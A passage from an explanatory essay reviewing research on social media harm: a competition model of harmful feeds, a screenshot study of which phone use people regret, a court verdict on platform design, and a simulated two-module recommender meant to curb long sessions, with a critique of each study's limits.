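| 50% | Half harmful | 0 | One fifth harmful | 0.30 |

When 10% of users are rational, the incumbent does best by letting them leave and showing the rest only harmful content. The entrant takes the rational users, but it can fill 30% of its feed with harmful content before they would rather use neither platform. Competition therefore helps nobody, and a slightly better entrant would just show the rational users more harmful content.

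When half the users are rational, competition forces the incumbent to cut harmful content to a fifth of its feed to keep them. At that level, the entrant couldn't win them over even with a harmless feed. Everyone then joins the incumbent, so the naive users also benefit from the cut.

Competition works worst when only some users are rational. If 30% are, an incumbent without competitors can make half of its feed harmful and still keep everybody. Facing an entrant, it would have to cut the harmful content much further to keep the rational users, so it mostly gives them up and exploits the rest. When rational users leave a platform, it loses its reason to limit harmful content, and the users who stay are worse off. Banchio and colleagues prove more generally that users are better off in any equilibrium where all of them join the incumbent than in one where some join the entrant.

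Both models are purely theoretical, and the second depends on a fairly extreme naivety, in which users ignore the harm altogether. Participants in the phone experiment don't seem to have been that naive, since they underestimated their future use by only 4% and most who could set limits did so. They may still have misjudged how their use affected them, because screen time is easier to predict than its effects.

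In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google had designed their platforms negligently and awarded $6 million in damages. In their brief on the subject, Allcott and colleagues would count a feature as addictive, and not just engaging, if users would choose in advance not to have it, even though they use it in the moment. A platform could test this by offering users a switch for autoplay that takes effect the next day.

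### What people say they regret

Unlike these studies, *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2025) asked people which minutes they regretted. The participants were 17 adult Android users in the United States. For a week, an app took a screenshot of each participant's phone every five seconds, while participants answered short surveys about what they were using it for. At the end of each day, they looked through their screenshots and marked the sessions they regretted. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, then sorted 34,313 screenshots by activity.

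Participants regretted social media more than other uses of their phones. Within social media, they were most likely to regret reading comments and viewing posts that an algorithm had recommended. Earlier work by Cho and colleagues, which Guo and colleagues cite, had also found that people regretted scrolling through feeds more than searching or messaging.

People regretted their phone use most when they had picked up the phone without a purpose. When they opened a social media app to communicate with someone, they ended up doing something else there over 60% of the time. They regretted these sessions only slightly more than the ones in which they did what they had intended. It therefore seems that drifting from a message to the feed is very common, but that people often don't mind it much.

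The drift also suggests how the explanations might work together. A student may keep Instagram because her friends write to her there, which is a reason to have the app but not to scroll. Each message brings her back to a screen where the feed is one tap away, and habit or temptation can then lead her to scroll. If she deleted the app to stop scrolling, she would also lose the messages.

The study is small despite its many screenshots. At five seconds each, they cover about 48 hours of phone use by 17 people, who all agreed to let researchers photograph their screens. The study also found only a correlation between recommended posts and regret. People may turn to recommended posts when they are bored or putting off work, and might have regretted that time however they spent it.

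Self-report has its own problems. Guo and colleagues deliberately didn't define regret, so one participant may have marked a session because the videos were bad and another because she should have been asleep. Going through the day's screenshots may also create regret, and some people may report it because they think they ought to. Gilovich and Medvec, whom Guo and colleagues cite, found that people regret things they did more in the short term and things they failed to do more in the long term. A question at the end of the day could therefore miss someone who regrets, years later, that she never learned the piano.

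### A recommender that discourages long sessions

If people regret drifting into long sessions, a recommender could try to prevent the drift. *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) simulates such a recommender with two modules. The first gets a point whenever the user accepts a recommendation and loses one when she rejects it. The second gets a point when she avoids content and loses one when her use is prolonged.

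The simulated user also has two parts, one that repeats whatever has been rewarding and one that plans ahead. A weight β sets how much the planning part counts. The user moves between healthy activities, short sessions and long sessions. A short session has a 50% chance of becoming a long one, and long sessions can have bad after-effects. The researchers ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each kind of user.

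When the recommender optimized only for engagement, users for whom most content was addictive mostly came to choose short-term rewards too often, which the researchers class as addiction. Users for whom little content was addictive gradually left the platform. Few settled into balanced use. Adding the second module made use more balanced, but over time many users left altogether, which few platforms would accept. The two-module system worked better when the first module learned slowly. The most stable version trained both modules on each user response. It substantially reduced addiction and, according to the researchers, did not sacrifice engagement. It still worked with 16 kinds of content instead of four.

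A simulation like this can show that two goals are compatible under stated rules, and it can expose a bad design before anyone uses it. This one showed that a simple brake can drive users away, which wasn't obvious in advance. But it can't show how often real users lose control of their sessions, because the researchers chose the 50% themselves. They also decided which states were healthy, whereas a real platform can observe only that someone has been watching for two hours, and that person may be enjoying a film. The simulation also leaves out rival platforms that could take the attention this one gives up.

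Real users can also respond in ways the simulation didn't include. The bedtime clips on the Chinese short-video platform were meant to shorten late-night sessions too, but lengthened them, probably because the recommender learned from the clips what else people would watch. To find out whether a paired recommender avoids this, a platform would have to try it on real users and ask them some weeks later whether they wanted to keep it.
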